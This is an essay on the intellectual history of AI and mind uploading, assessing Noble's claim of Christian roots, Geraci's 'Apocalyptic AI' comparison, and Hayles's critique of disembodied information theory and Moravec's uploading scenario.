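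The strongest case in the chapter is George Boole, the nineteenth-century mathematician whose two-valued algebra underlies digital computers. Boole was intensely religious and thought that studying how the mind works brought him closer to God. He saw his logic as religious work, so Noble does not need to guess at an unconscious motive. *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, a recent essay by Labowe-Stoll that makes a case much like Noble's, adds that Boole had what he called a mystical experience at seventeen. It also connects Boole's use of the number one for the class of all things with his Unitarian belief in the oneness of the universe.

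The evidence for Alan Turing is much weaker. Noble quotes Turing's statement that people who built thinking machines would be "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls He creates", and cites his suggestion that souls might migrate into machines. *Of God and the Machine*, a sympathetic review in the Los Angeles Times, concedes that Turing was perhaps being sarcastic.

The line about mansions comes from Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in his reply to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. Turing wrote that he could not accept any part of this objection, but he answered it in theological terms to show that it failed even for a believer. He then added that theological arguments did not much impress him. The remark about migrating souls is a joke about people who find the idea of thinking machines too dreadful to believe. Turing thought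 they needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they might look for it in the transmigration of souls. Labowe-Stoll uses the same two remarks and wrongly writes that Turing did not reject the theological objection.

Noble also cites the postcards that Turing sent shortly before his death in 1954, under the title "Messages from the Unseen World". They are full of religious imagery and harder to dismiss. But Turing wrote them long after his main work on computing, so they cannot show why he did that work.

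Marvin Minsky did not use religious vocabulary. Trotter reports that Noble places him among the researchers who worked for ARPA (now DARPA), which wanted fast computer simulations of human thought. Noble also counts him among those who hoped to live on in machines. Labowe-Stoll quotes Minsky asking whether people should "roboticize ourselves and stop dying", and acknowledges that he thought the soul a refuge for lazy thinkers. Minsky's 1994 article opens with a plainer reason for wanting to live longer, which is that people want wisdom and wealth but their health often fails before they get them. People of every religion and of none commonly wish to live longer, so the wish is weak evidence of a specifically Christian inheritance.

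Noble was amused to find that Minsky, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, all believed they were descended from Rabbi Löw of Prague. In Jewish legend, Löw brought a clay figure, the Golem, to life. The story suits a history of artificial beings well, but it does not fit easily into Noble's history, which runs through Franciscans, Puritans and Freemasons.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, ranked the arrival of artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life as one of the three great events in history. He taught courses on "saving the world" at MIT and Stanford, and hoped that a "global algorithm" would bring peace and harmony. He also bought a Caribbean island and fortified it as a refuge from nuclear war. Noble reads all this as a search for salvation. But nuclear war was a real danger, and the New York reviewer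 complains that Noble calls any fear of it apocalyptic, "however rational".

The AI researcher Daniel Crevier made the most direct connection with Christian doctrine. In a passage that Noble cites and The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes, Crevier said that belief in survival after death was compatible with the idea that the mind arises from physical processes. He added that a machine could support a mind in place of a body. Noble remarked, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?" Crevier was arguing that a physical theory of mind leaves room for religious belief, which does not show that a wish for resurrection led him to the theory.

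Noble names Danny Hillis among those who hoped for immortality through machines. Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines, which hosted the 1992 workshop Vinge described. Rough Type's *The other digital dualism* cites a 1992 statement by Hillis as a stark example of the view that the brain's logic and data can exist apart from its physical form. The critic David Golumbia finds the same view among believers in the singularity. He thinks they treat mind as "special stuff", as Descartes did, while professing to be materialists. Noble's argument linking Descartes to modern AI depends on a similar charge. Moravec could have objected that a pattern is not a kind of stuff and always needs matter to carry it.

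Noble takes his grandest quotations from Moravec, including the remark about backup copies and a passage in which a civilisation spreads outward from the sun, turning lifeless matter into mind, until perhaps the whole universe thinks and there is "an eternity of pure cerebration". Moravec invited this religious reading when he wrote in *Mind Children*, as excerpted by organism.earth, that the words "postbiological" or even "supernatural" best described the coming world. But Christians hope that particular people will live for ever, and Moravec's uploads would not fulfil that hope because they merge and edit themselves.

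Several of the other people Noble quotes wrote about AI for the public. Pamela McCorduck, who called the enterprise "god-like", chronicled the field. Rudy Rucker, who said it was humanity's "manifest destiny" to pass intelligence on to computers, wrote science fiction as well as mathematics. Their words are good evidence of how people presented AI to general readers, but much weaker evidence of why programmers worked on it.

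Noble seems not to have addressed whether uploading is feasible. The reviewers who describe the chapter report no discussion of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, or of his argument that a copied person survives. Noble comes closest in the book's conclusion, where he quotes another historian to say that the religion of technology rests on hopes for "a total salvation which technology cannot fulfill". But an engineer could build a working copy of someone's brain without bringing about total salvation, so this claim leaves open whether uploading is possible.

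### From quotation to motive

To infer AI researchers' motives from these quotations, Noble has to show that the hope of immortality and perfection passed from medieval monks to modern engineers, and that it affected what the engineers did. Showing that both groups spoke of it is not enough. According to The New York Review of Books, he concedes that most researchers in AI and in artificial life (the attempt to create lifelike processes in computers) were "professed agnostics or atheists", but maintains that they "remained mired in an essentially medieval milieu of Christian mythology".

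The idea of an unconscious motive lets Noble's thesis cover engineers who aren't religious, but it also makes the thesis very hard to refute. A devout engineer counts as evidence for it, and so does an atheist who uses a religious image. The reviewer calls the argument "virtually self-confirming". When one of the founders of the Human Genome Project spoke of a "vision of the grail", Noble took the phrase as a sure sign of medieval Christianity's lasting influence. The reviewer points out that, by the same method, NASA's use of the names Mercury, Saturn and Apollo would prove that the ancient gods still matter to modern minds.

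Noble had better evidence of religious belief in spaceflight than in artificial intelligence. Edwin Aldrin, a Presbyterian Sunday-school teacher, asked Mission Control for radio silence after landing on the moon and took communion with a kit from his pastor. Aldrin was openly religious, so Noble did not need to infer an unconscious belief. Even so, Aldrin's faith does not explain why the United States government paid for the rocket. In the AI chapter, Noble usually has evidence of neither open belief nor a link between belief and funding.

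The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich's study of researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico gives Noble some support. The Frailest Thing reports that he found Jewish and Christian creation stories "haunted" their discussions of why a computer might count as a world or a universe. Helmreich spent time among the researchers rather than relying only on striking lines from their books. His finding concerns one institute, and it shows religious stories affecting how people imagined their work, which is less than Noble claimed. But it suggests that atheists can inherit such stories without noticing.

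### Needs that nobody meant to meet

Noble wanted to explain why such impressive technologies had done so little to meet ordinary people's basic needs. In a passage Stalder quotes, he answered that "they have never really been about meeting them". He thought their makers had aimed to rise above mortal concerns altogether, so the needs of mortals, or of the earth, hardly mattered to them. Noble called this religion a menace. He hoped to turn technical skill towards "more worldly and humane ends", though Trotter complains that he scarcely described these ends or explained how to achieve them.

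This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. If religion inspired the medieval arts, it also inspired much useful work, and the reviewer for the Los Angeles Times credits those religious visions with launching a thousand years of progress that most people would call beneficial. A religious motive therefore cannot by itself explain why modern technologists neglect human needs. Noble saw this problem. He wrote that dreams of escaping mortality had once brought some practical relief, but that the pursuit of transcendence had perhaps now outrun such earthly purposes, a change he then needed to explain.

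Money is one obvious alternative explanation. Noble admits in passing that military and political pressures account for the huge sums spent on AI, nuclear power and space. The New York reviewer objects that Noble never considers how this affects his main argument, although his earlier books had put such pressures first. Trotter mentions an example from Noble's AI chapter, in which the first "virtual communities" were tank crews training together on linked simulators. The army wanted crews that could win battles, which is enough to explain why the simulators did nothing for anyone's basic needs.

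A defender could say that the funders and the researchers had different motives. Generals may pay for a machine to win wars while the people who design it dream of immortality. This is plausible, but then the dream might explain only why a researcher chose the career or worked late in the laboratory. The generals would still determine the size of the budget and much of what it bought.

### What the reviewers disputed

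Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies at the University of Dayton, reverses Noble's explanation. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, he suggests that people are interested in technology anyway and then justify it in whatever terms their culture respects, so the religious language comes after the work and does not explain it. An inventor in medieval Europe had good reason to say that a new device pleased God, because the neighbours might otherwise suspect worldliness or even magic. Some late medieval thinkers did have to defend themselves against charges of irreligion.

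Barnes supports this by noting that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new glass-making techniques all came before Joachim of Fiore. Noble, however, starts with Erigena, who lived about three centuries before Joachim, and this weakens the point. But Erigena was a philosopher at a royal court, and a defender of Noble would have to show that the people who made horse collars and windmills had heard of Erigena's ideas or cared about them.

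Barnes concludes that people justify technology on religious grounds in religious times but not in less religious ones. Noble's defenders can best reply by pointing out that Moravec and Crevier worked in a largely secular profession, where talk of immortality was more likely to embarrass a researcher than to protect one. If religious language were only a way to gain respectability, they would have had little reason to use it.

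Barnes could answer that the researchers were also writing for the American public, which was far more religious than their colleagues. Geraci's reading is otherwise closer to Noble's, but he gives this answer some support when he says that popular authors on AI use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. A historian could test the two views by comparing what the same researchers wrote in popular books, grant applications and private letters. If the promises of immortality appeared only in the popular books, Barnes would be right about them. Noble did not make this comparison, and the New York reviewer notes that he seldom cites scientific journals.

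Barnes also asks how many people shared these beliefs. He accepts that Noble showed many engineers and astronauts in the space programme were religious, but says Noble did not show what proportion of them connected their faith with their work. He finds the same gap in the last few chapters, and wants to know about the people who proposed and paid for the projects as well as those who carried them out. Noble says that longings for life in a machine "are common" in the AI community, but gives no figures for how many people have them.

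A defender of Noble could reply that a few leading people matter more than the average researcher. Minsky and Moravec ran laboratories and shaped what the public expected of AI, and a tradition can influence a field even if most people in the field never think about it. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the narrower thesis that Christian hopes influenced the long-range visions of some prominent researchers, while most of their colleagues may have had other motives.

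Stalder enjoyed the book and thought its radicalism made it rewarding, but he objects that Noble sees only the millenarian side of Christianity and doesn't distinguish between its branches, not even between Protestants and Catholics. He finds it strange that Noble ignores Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the classic study of how different doctrines produced different conduct. Weber argued, for example, that Calvinists could not know whether God had chosen them for salvation, and that many looked for reassurance in disciplined work. Such a believer might build excellent machines without hoping to recover Adam's powers. Noble would have to show that millenarian hopes contributed something that this discipline did not.

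A defender might answer that the hope Noble describes passed from Catholic friars to Puritans and then to Freemasons, and that its spread across doctrines is part of his argument. But in the case of AI, the differences between doctrines matter a great deal. Erigena and Francis Bacon wanted to restore what Adam had lost, and Adam had a body. Christians have traditionally expected God to raise the dead in bodies too. Moravec's surgeon discards the body, which puts Moravec's hope much closer to Descartes's wish to think without a body than to the medieval hope Noble begins with.

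The Frailest Thing calls the religion of technology a Christian heresy because it keeps the hope of life after death but drops the resurrection of the body and the need for God's grace. The religion of technology also has no last judgment. Noble could accept the description, because a heresy descends from the religion it departs from. He would then have to explain how a tradition that began by honoring manual work came to despise the body.

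The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks part of the trouble is the word "religion", which Noble uses in at least five senses. At one extreme it means the belief that technology will prepare the world for Christ's return, and at the other the secular idea that inventions make life easier. The secular sense is so broad that it makes almost anyone who has ever improved anything religious. The reviewer adds that Christian millenarianism hardly explains the inventiveness of the Japanese or the Soviet achievements in space. Noble set out to describe a Western tradition, so he need not deny that other societies had other reasons to build rockets and robots. But if they did, advanced technology does not require Christian hopes, and the claim that those hopes were the driving force in the West has to rest on direct evidence about Western engineers.

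### Midgley on science as a source of salvation

Before Noble, the British moral philosopher Mary Midgley had found a promise of salvation in modern science. She published *Science as Salvation* in 1992, and Noble borrowed her phrase about "offering salvation by technical fix" in his closing pages. Midgley was interested in the prophecies that some scientists include in their books, often near the end, in which intelligence leaves the flesh behind and spreads through the universe. One of her examples was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who predicted in 1929 that people would sooner or later have to choose between abandoning their bodies and abandoning their lives, because "after all it is the brain that counts".

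Midgley argued as a philosopher that these prophecies go far beyond anything the science supports and draw on its prestige, an argument that did not depend on a chain of influence from the ninth century. She thought everyone needs a faith or a guiding picture of the world, so she did not object to scientists having one. She worried that readers would take such a picture for a scientific result and fail to examine it as they would any other moral or religious vision.

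Barnes's question about proportions therefore does little damage to her case, because the number of scientists who shared Bernal's prophecy does not affect whether it has scientific support. But she claims less about history than Noble does, since a prophecy can go beyond the evidence without being the reason anyone built anything.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, began by comparing texts. Comparing two sets of beliefs is enough to show that they are alike, but to show that one came from the other, a scholar also has to find how it was passed on. English "much" and Spanish "mucho", for example, look alike and mean nearly the same thing but have separate origins.

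Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. These writers felt alienated from the world, longed for God to establish a heavenly new one, and expected people to receive purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci found all three elements in popular books on robotics. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) also lists a division of the universe into mind and body, which AI authors extend to software and hardware. The table sets out the comparison as Geraci develops it in these works and in his 2010 article.

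| | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will put it right | God's plan, fixed in advance | The inevitable progress of evolution and technology |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A universe of computation |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A robot body at first, later a simulated one |
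| The dead | God raises them | Future minds simulate them in fine detail |
| The order of events | In Revelation, Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem | A robot-run paradise on earth, then the end of biological life as the leading form |

Geraci's comparison is close, and closer than Noble's, because it matches whole stories rather than assorted remarks. It is also selective, since it equates a nuisance such as slow memory with the wickedness that ancient authors expected God to punish. Geraci notes that some of the authors he groups together do not fit every point of the comparison. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Vinge fits even less well, since he thought the change might kill everyone and described no saving power that would prevent it.

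Geraci makes a causal claim as well as a comparison. In 2010 he wrote that beliefs in uploading and transcendent machines "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He attributes this influence to the surrounding culture. People who grow up where stories of a coming paradise are everywhere may use the same plot without having read Joachim of Fiore or the Book of Revelation. This is easier to believe than a continuous tradition among engineers, but harder to trace in any one person. Moravec's stated influences, for example, include a good deal of science fiction, which could have given him this plot or a different one.

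Geraci draws a comparison with Japan that Noble lacked. In Shinto, the sacred can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and when companies first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals in the factories. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori later said that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In Buddhist thought the Buddha-nature is in everything, so a robot needs no human mind inside it to have a place in the sacred order. As Geraci points out, Mori did not mean that robots would meditate, and he has denied that we can be sure they will ever be conscious.

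Japan's inventiveness is a problem for Noble's argument, since he used Christianity to explain why people pursue technology so hard. It is not a problem for Geraci, who uses religion to explain what people hope robots will do and how readily they welcome them. But Japan and the United States also differ in their industries, military spending and popular fiction, which might explain the contrast instead. A stronger test would be to find uploading enthusiasts who grew up in Japan, or Western engineers from families with no Christian or Jewish background, and see whether their hopes follow the same pattern.

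Later writers still use Geraci's comparison. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites Geraci's 2008 article to describe a dream of paradise that current promoters of AI share with Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci has also published criticism of the comparison. He and Robinson introduced an essay in which Syed Mustafa Ali argues that the account of Apocalyptic AI leaves out the history of race and colonialism, and they called his critique powerful.

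Geraci also partly met Barnes's demand for evidence about practitioners. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university. There he could ask roboticists whether they shared the hopes in the popular books and whether those hopes affected what they chose to build. One university cannot represent the whole field, and Moravec's colleagues were more likely than most to have heard about uploading. But their answers bear directly on motive, which Noble had mostly inferred from striking sentences in print.

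## Hayles and the reading of uploading as a mistake about information

Noble and Geraci traced the hope of uploading to religion. Hayles was more interested in Moravec's assumptions than in his hopes, and she found a much more recent source in a definition of information that American engineers adopted in the late 1940s.

Hayles recalls enjoying the variety of Moravec's robots in *Mind Children* until she reached the operation in which a surgeon moves a patient's mind into a computer. Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how someone so obviously intelligent could believe that mind could be separated from body and, even if it could, how anyone could expect consciousness to stay the same in an entirely different medium. She was asking both whether uploading could work and how people came to believe in it. Most of her book is about the second question.

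She soon noticed the same assumption elsewhere. Norbert Wiener had suggested in the 1950s that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being, and the crew of *Star Trek* travelled by a similar method. Molecular biologists wrote as if the body merely expressed a code. Hayles spent six years reading archives, interviewing scientists and visiting virtual-reality laboratories to find out where the idea came from.

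Hayles's summary of the operation is a little unfair to Moravec. In her version, the surgeon purees the brain and transfers the information in each layer to a computer. In Moravec's, the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer and adjusts it until the outputs match. Someone could believe that two mechanisms can behave alike without thinking of information as a substance that flows between them.

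### Shannon's measure

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published a mathematical theory of communication. Engineers needed to know how many messages a line could carry, regardless of what customers said on it. Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable that message was among all those the source could have sent.

A coin toss shows how this works. The information in a result, counted in bits, is the logarithm to base 2 of one divided by the probability of that result. With a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of one half, so either result carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten:

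- Heads: log₂ (1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits
- Tails: log₂ (1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits
- Average: (0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 3.32) ≈ 0.47 bits

A report of the weighted coin carries less than half as much information on average, because the listener could usually have guessed it. A coin with two heads would give no information. With a good code, an engineer could send the results of a thousand tosses of the weighted coin in roughly 470 binary digits.

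The calculation does not depend on what the toss is for or how its outcome is reported. The result is the same whether the coin decides who washes the dishes or who goes to prison, and whether the report travels as ink, sound or electrical pulses. Hayles gives the example of a gambler who uses a telephone keypad to tell a bookmaker which of thirty-two horses the bet is on. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the horse, since log₂ 32 = 5, and the gambler could give the same answers with a lamp.

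Shannon had a good reason to leave meaning out of his measure of information, because meaning changes with the situation. "It's raining" is news to someone in a windowless office but not to someone standing in the rain. If the measure depended on meaning, the same sentence would have a different value for each of them, and an engineer could hardly design a telephone line around it.

### MacKay and the Macy conferences

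Much of the argument about this definition took place at the Macy conferences, which the Josiah Macy Foundation funded in the 1940s and early 1950s. The participants were founding cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They included Wiener, von Neumann, Shannon and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, along with psychologists and anthropologists. Speakers sketched a few ideas, and the others argued about them.

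The mixture of fields encouraged people to borrow one another's words. Shannon used "information" for a quantity that depended on probabilities, while the anthropologist Gregory Bateson applied the word to initiation rituals and took it to mean a difference that makes a difference. Shannon disliked these broader uses. When Alex Bavelas spoke about communication in groups, Shannon replied that he did not see a very close connection between his measure and Bavelas's problem, which concerned what people should say and to whom.

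Donald MacKay, a British researcher, wanted a theory of information that included meaning. He called Shannon's quantity "selective information", because it measures the choice of one message from a set, and added "structural information", which tells the receiver how to take the message. If a joke falls flat and the speaker explains that it was a joke, the explanation carries structural information. MacKay proposed measuring structural information by the change it produced in the receiver's mind. By that standard, "It's raining" carries more information to an office worker, who may go and find an umbrella, than to someone who is already wet. Murphy, reviewing Hayles's book in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, describes MacKay as putting an embodied presence back into the system.

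Hayles gives practical reasons why Shannon's definition won. To use MacKay's, engineers would have had to measure states of mind, which nobody could do at the time. Observing the change in a listener would also change the observer, so a second observer would have to measure the first, and so on without end. Shannon offered a single number and theorems that held for every medium. His definition became standard in the United States, although MacKay's remained important in Britain. In 1968 Nicolas Tzannes, an information theorist working for the US government, was still trying to make MacKay's approach workable. He observed that Shannon and Wiener defined information by what it is, and MacKay by what it does.

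Hayles argues that the engineers had sensible reasons for their choice but could have chosen otherwise, and that later writers forgot there had been a choice.

### From telephone lines to persons

Hayles uses McCulloch's work to connect a measure designed for telephone lines with the question of whether a person can survive in a computer. In 1943, McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of the nerve cell. Their model neuron fires when the signals exciting it exceed those inhibiting it by a set amount, and otherwise stays silent. If neuron C fires only when A and B both do, its firing represents the statement "A and B are both true". A network of such cells can carry out long chains of logic, and McCulloch concluded that brains compute thought the way electronic computers calculate numbers.

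The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber objected in a 1947 letter that a robot might learn to do innumerable things that a nervous system does and still do them by different methods. McCulloch answered that his theory was general enough to fit both robot and man. Hayles thinks this answer shows where the reasoning goes wrong. McCulloch had arrived at the theory by leaving out most of what real neurons do, and then treated the living brain as one untidy example of it.

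She calls this move the "Platonic backhand", after Plato's doctrine that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The error is to assume that whatever a theory leaves out is unimportant in reality. Simplifying is not itself a mistake, since every theory leaves something out. She credits McCulloch with partly resisting the error, because he kept insisting that a signal exists only as a physical event and complained about colleagues who forgot this.

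Machines helped make the comparison with living things persuasive. Shannon built a device that could find its way through a maze, and the conference members called it a rat. William Grey Walter's robot tortoise returned to its cage to recharge when its batteries ran low. By the 1990s, people who used cash machines and the internet could watch information move without seeing the equipment that moved it. Hayles quotes a manifesto co-written by the futurist Alvin Toffler that called "the overthrow of matter" the central event of the twentieth century.

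In Hayles's account, Shannon took information out of its context to solve an engineering problem, and decades later Moravec took Shannon's theory out of its own context by applying it to minds. Moravec argued for pattern identity rather than simply assuming it, but he relied on comparing a person to a printed message, and Hayles's history is meant to make readers suspicious of that comparison.

### The Moravec test

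Hayles pairs Moravec's uploading operation with Turing's 1950 imitation game. In the game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. In the better-known version, one of the two is a machine, and Turing proposed to count it as thinking if the questioner could not pick it out. Hayles points out that the wall between the rooms hides everyone's body, so only words count. She suggests calling uploading the "Moravec test" and describes it as the logical successor to Turing's. Turing wanted to show that machines can think, and Moravec wanted to show that a machine can hold a human consciousness.

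Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thought that the man and the woman in the imitation game were a red herring, because a man who successfully imitated a woman would have proved nothing. Hayles disagrees. She notes that Turing presents the man-woman and human-machine versions in parallel, and argues that both separate the body in the room from the person who appears on the screen. She argues that the details of thinking depend on the body that does it, but says explicitly that embodiment does not mark a line between thinking humans and unthinking machines.

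Moravec's operation, however, is a poor test of whether the patient survives. She could notice a bad program when she pressed her button, but with a perfect one she would say she felt the same whether she had survived or been replaced by a likeness. Turing also had a modest reason for hiding the bodies, which was to keep a judge from marking a machine down for its appearance. He did not ignore bodies altogether, since near the end of his paper he considered giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it like a child.

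### What Hayles means by "posthuman"

Hayles lists four assumptions that mark the posthuman view, while warning that the list is suggestive and not a strict definition:

1. The pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, so having a biological body is an accident of history.
2. Consciousness is a late and minor product of evolution, although Western thinkers have long taken it for the whole self.
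3. The body is the first prosthesis that people learn to use, so replacing parts of it with other devices continues something that began before birth.
4. Humans can join seamlessly with intelligent machines, because no essential difference separates the two.

Hayles considers the fourth assumption the most important. None of the assumptions requires an implant, so someone with an ordinary body can be posthuman. She had caught herself saying, for example, that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted to go to the shops.

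Moravec plainly accepts the first, third and fourth assumptions, but the second fits him badly. He designed the operation so that the patient would never lose her train of thought, so he can hardly have considered consciousness a minor by-product. Hayles thinks he goes wrong here by combining a new picture of the human being, as a pattern that machines can carry, with a much older picture of the self.

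Hayles takes her account of the liberal self from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke the idea that each individual is "essentially the proprietor of his own person or capacities". Such a self owns a body, as someone owns a house, but is not identical with it. Hayles argues that this let philosophers speak of a universal human subject, since they could ignore sex, race and every other bodily difference. She also cites Gillian Brown's study of anorexia, in which one sufferer describes the body as a kingdom to be ruled by a tyrant. Uploading goes further, because the self leaves the body behind. On this reading, Moravec preserves the liberal self and makes it immortal.

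Possessive individualism describes the uploading operation well, but not the merging and editing of minds that Moravec expected to follow. If a person keeps giving up parts of herself, eventually no one is left to be the owner that possessive individualism requires.

### Finitude and partnership

Hayles does not want to restore the self that Hobbes and Locke described. She associates it with domination and says she does not mourn its passing. She thinks it fitted, at best, the small fraction of people with enough wealth and leisure to imagine themselves as independent and in full control of their lives.

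Hayles does not oppose intelligent machines either. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that people must never hand over judgement to computers. Hayles replies that programs can already make some judgements, occasionally better than people do, and that conscious control was always partly an illusion. She prefers the work of Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships and found that the crew, charts and instruments together located the ship. When the steering on one navy vessel suddenly failed, this system of people and equipment settled on a new way of working before any of the crew understood what it was.

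In John Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, though he knows no Chinese. Searle concluded that machines that manipulate symbols this way do not understand them. Hutchins replies that the room as a whole knows Chinese, even though the man does not. Hayles adds that modern people are often in the man's position, since they use cars and fax machines whose workings they could not explain.

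Hayles wanted a posthuman who would use such machines without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality" and would accept finitude as a condition of being human. She believed that the meaning of "posthuman" was still open in 1999, and that people should argue about it before habits of thought became fixed.

This wish is in some tension with her view of the will. She calls conscious mastery a story that consciousness tells itself, yet she urges her readers to choose one future over another. She could reply that a choice can be real without being sovereign, as when a crew decides on a course together. But she does not explain how much choice her posthuman retains.

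### What the history can show

Hayles says she objects to separating information from matter, not to information theory itself. In her history, she makes a good case that people chose this separation for particular purposes and that enthusiasts later treated it as a discovery about the world. She also shows that many people who talked about moving minds had assumed that a mind would survive the move.

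An unproved assumption can still be true, though. Many nineteenth-century chemists used atoms for convenience in their calculations but doubted that they existed, and atoms turned out to be real. A historian who had shown in 1860 that chemists adopted atoms for convenience would not have shown whether atoms existed.

Uploading also probably does not depend on Shannon's definition. Suppose MacKay's definition had won, and engineers measured information by the change it makes in a receiver. A copy of a woman's mind that was faithful enough to react as she does would change in the same ways on hearing the same words, so it would preserve the meaning that MacKay cared about. If nobody can make such a copy, uploading fails under either definition.

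Hayles points out that information always needs a medium, whether paper, a screen or a living body. Moravec agreed, and thought a computer would be an adequate medium for a human mind. To refute him, she has to show that a human mind needs a human body or something very like one.

In her last chapter, Hayles argues that the body is the product of a long evolutionary history that machines do not share. She thinks it naive to suppose that this history does not affect human thought and action at every level. That history is a good reason to expect a machine designed from nothing to think differently from a person. It is a weaker objection to uploading, because the surgeon would copy whatever evolution did to the brain. Her point applies better to the rest of the body, which the surgeon throws away. Moravec partly accepted this when he said that an uploaded human would need a simulated body to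 stay sane.

Hayles, too, makes a concession when she writes that an abstract pattern can never fully capture a living body "unless it is as prolix and noisy as the body itself". If a sufficiently noisy pattern would do, the dispute is about how much detail a copy must include. Her objection applies to the efficient programs with which Moravec hoped to save computing power, but much less to a vastly larger simulation of every cell in the body. Minsky had argued that most of the detail makes no difference to how a brain works. Experiments on nerve cells might settle whether he was right, but historical archives cannot.

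Hayles's argument is more effective against Minsky's estimate that a lifetime's memories would fit on a compact disc. The estimate leaves out what kind of mind could use them. Without the brain that formed them, the memories might be as useless as a diary in a private code. Shannon deliberately set aside this dependence on the receiver, which MacKay wanted to include in the account of communication.

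### Her critics

Dennis Weiss, a philosopher at York College of Pennsylvania, reviewed Hayles's book in *Posthuman Pleasures* (2000). He calls her account of how information lost its body persuasive and recommends it to technological enthusiasts, but he is much less happy with the alternative she offers.

He argues that she brings back the dualism she set out to overcome. She wants to treat a human being as a whole, but she repeatedly describes the body as something noisy, unruly and resistant that always escapes description. This separates pattern from flesh again. Hayles might answer that a map can leave out most of a forest without there being two kinds of forest. But then the pattern differs from the body only in being less complete, and a better scanner is supposed to remove that difference.

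Weiss also complains that Hayles offers a false choice between the self-owning individual and a loose collection of agents with nobody in charge. Western philosophers have proposed many other selves. David Hume doubted that there was a fixed self long before cybernetics. Daniel Dennett and Antonio Damasio accept much of modern brain science and still find a place for a self, which Dennett describes as the centre of the story formed by a living body's biography. Weiss thinks this matters in practice, because someone who chose to join a system may enjoy it, while someone who suddenly finds that others have joined them to it may be terrified. He cites the therapist Jane Flax, who warns that people who celebrate a decentred self forget how frightening life is for patients who lack a stable one.

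His remaining objection is that Hayles is inconsistent. She shows how Wiener and others treated convenient metaphors as facts, yet she describes consciousness as a subsystem running its program. She admits that evolutionary psychologists borrowed their picture of the mind from computing, but then relies on evolution as though this hardly mattered. She needed to defend her appeal to evolution more carefully, since it is one of her main reasons for thinking that the body shapes thought.

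Murphy is friendlier and thinks that Hayles succeeds in displacing the fantasy of life without a body, but he objects that the embodied person she describes has remarkably few particular bodily features. She says that the liberal self became universal by ignoring race and sex, but she explores neither in much depth, and the novelists she looks to for the posthuman future are all men. This objection leaves her case against uploading intact but weakens her alternative, because a general notion of embodiment can overlook the differences between bodies almost as easily as the idea of a pattern can.

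David Cecchetto goes further in *Humanesis*, a book on theories of the posthuman. His chapter *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism* credits her with making "posthuman" a serious term in the humanities, but argues that she restores the humanist ethics she claims to leave behind. Her closing call to shape a future good for humans and other forms of life does sound like something a humanist might write. This is less of a problem for Hayles than for someone who wanted a complete break with humanism, because she had said from the start that new ideas of the human carry old ones with them.

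### Second thoughts

Hayles (2005), in *My Mother Was a Computer*, revised the earlier book's contrast between disembodied information and an embodied human world. The title refers to the 1930s and 1940s, when a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, employed to do calculations. Since 1999, mobile devices, satellite networks and the internet had spread through everyday life in rich countries, and Hayles now found the contrast too simple. She remained committed to embodiment but no longer treated it as the opposite of computation.

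Hayles adopted the word "intermediation" for the way bodies, texts and machines continually alter one another. A novelist who writes on a computer may produce a printed book shaped by software that its readers never see. If Hayles is right about such cases, critics cannot defend the body simply by separating it from computers. But this idea does little to settle the question about uploading, because a person's thinking may be thoroughly shaped by her telephone and still stop when her brain does.

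The 2005 book also examines the idea that the universe is a vast computation, which the scientist Stephen Wolfram had defended at length. Hayles compares this with the eighteenth-century belief in a clockwork universe, which took hold when people had recently built excellent clocks. She thinks it is no coincidence that the idea of a computational universe appeared in an age of computers. Cecchetto observes that she attacks the ideology of this view and not its "facticity", or whether it is true. The clockwork comparison is a good reason for caution, but the clockwork metaphor also accompanied Newton's laws, which predicted the movements of the planets very well.

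Hayles had already argued in 1999 that even if everything consists of computation, bodies can arise from it as easily as from atoms. Atoms are mostly empty, she pointed out, but nobody concludes that people can stop taking up space. Someone could therefore accept Wolfram's physics and still think that a human mind needs a human body.

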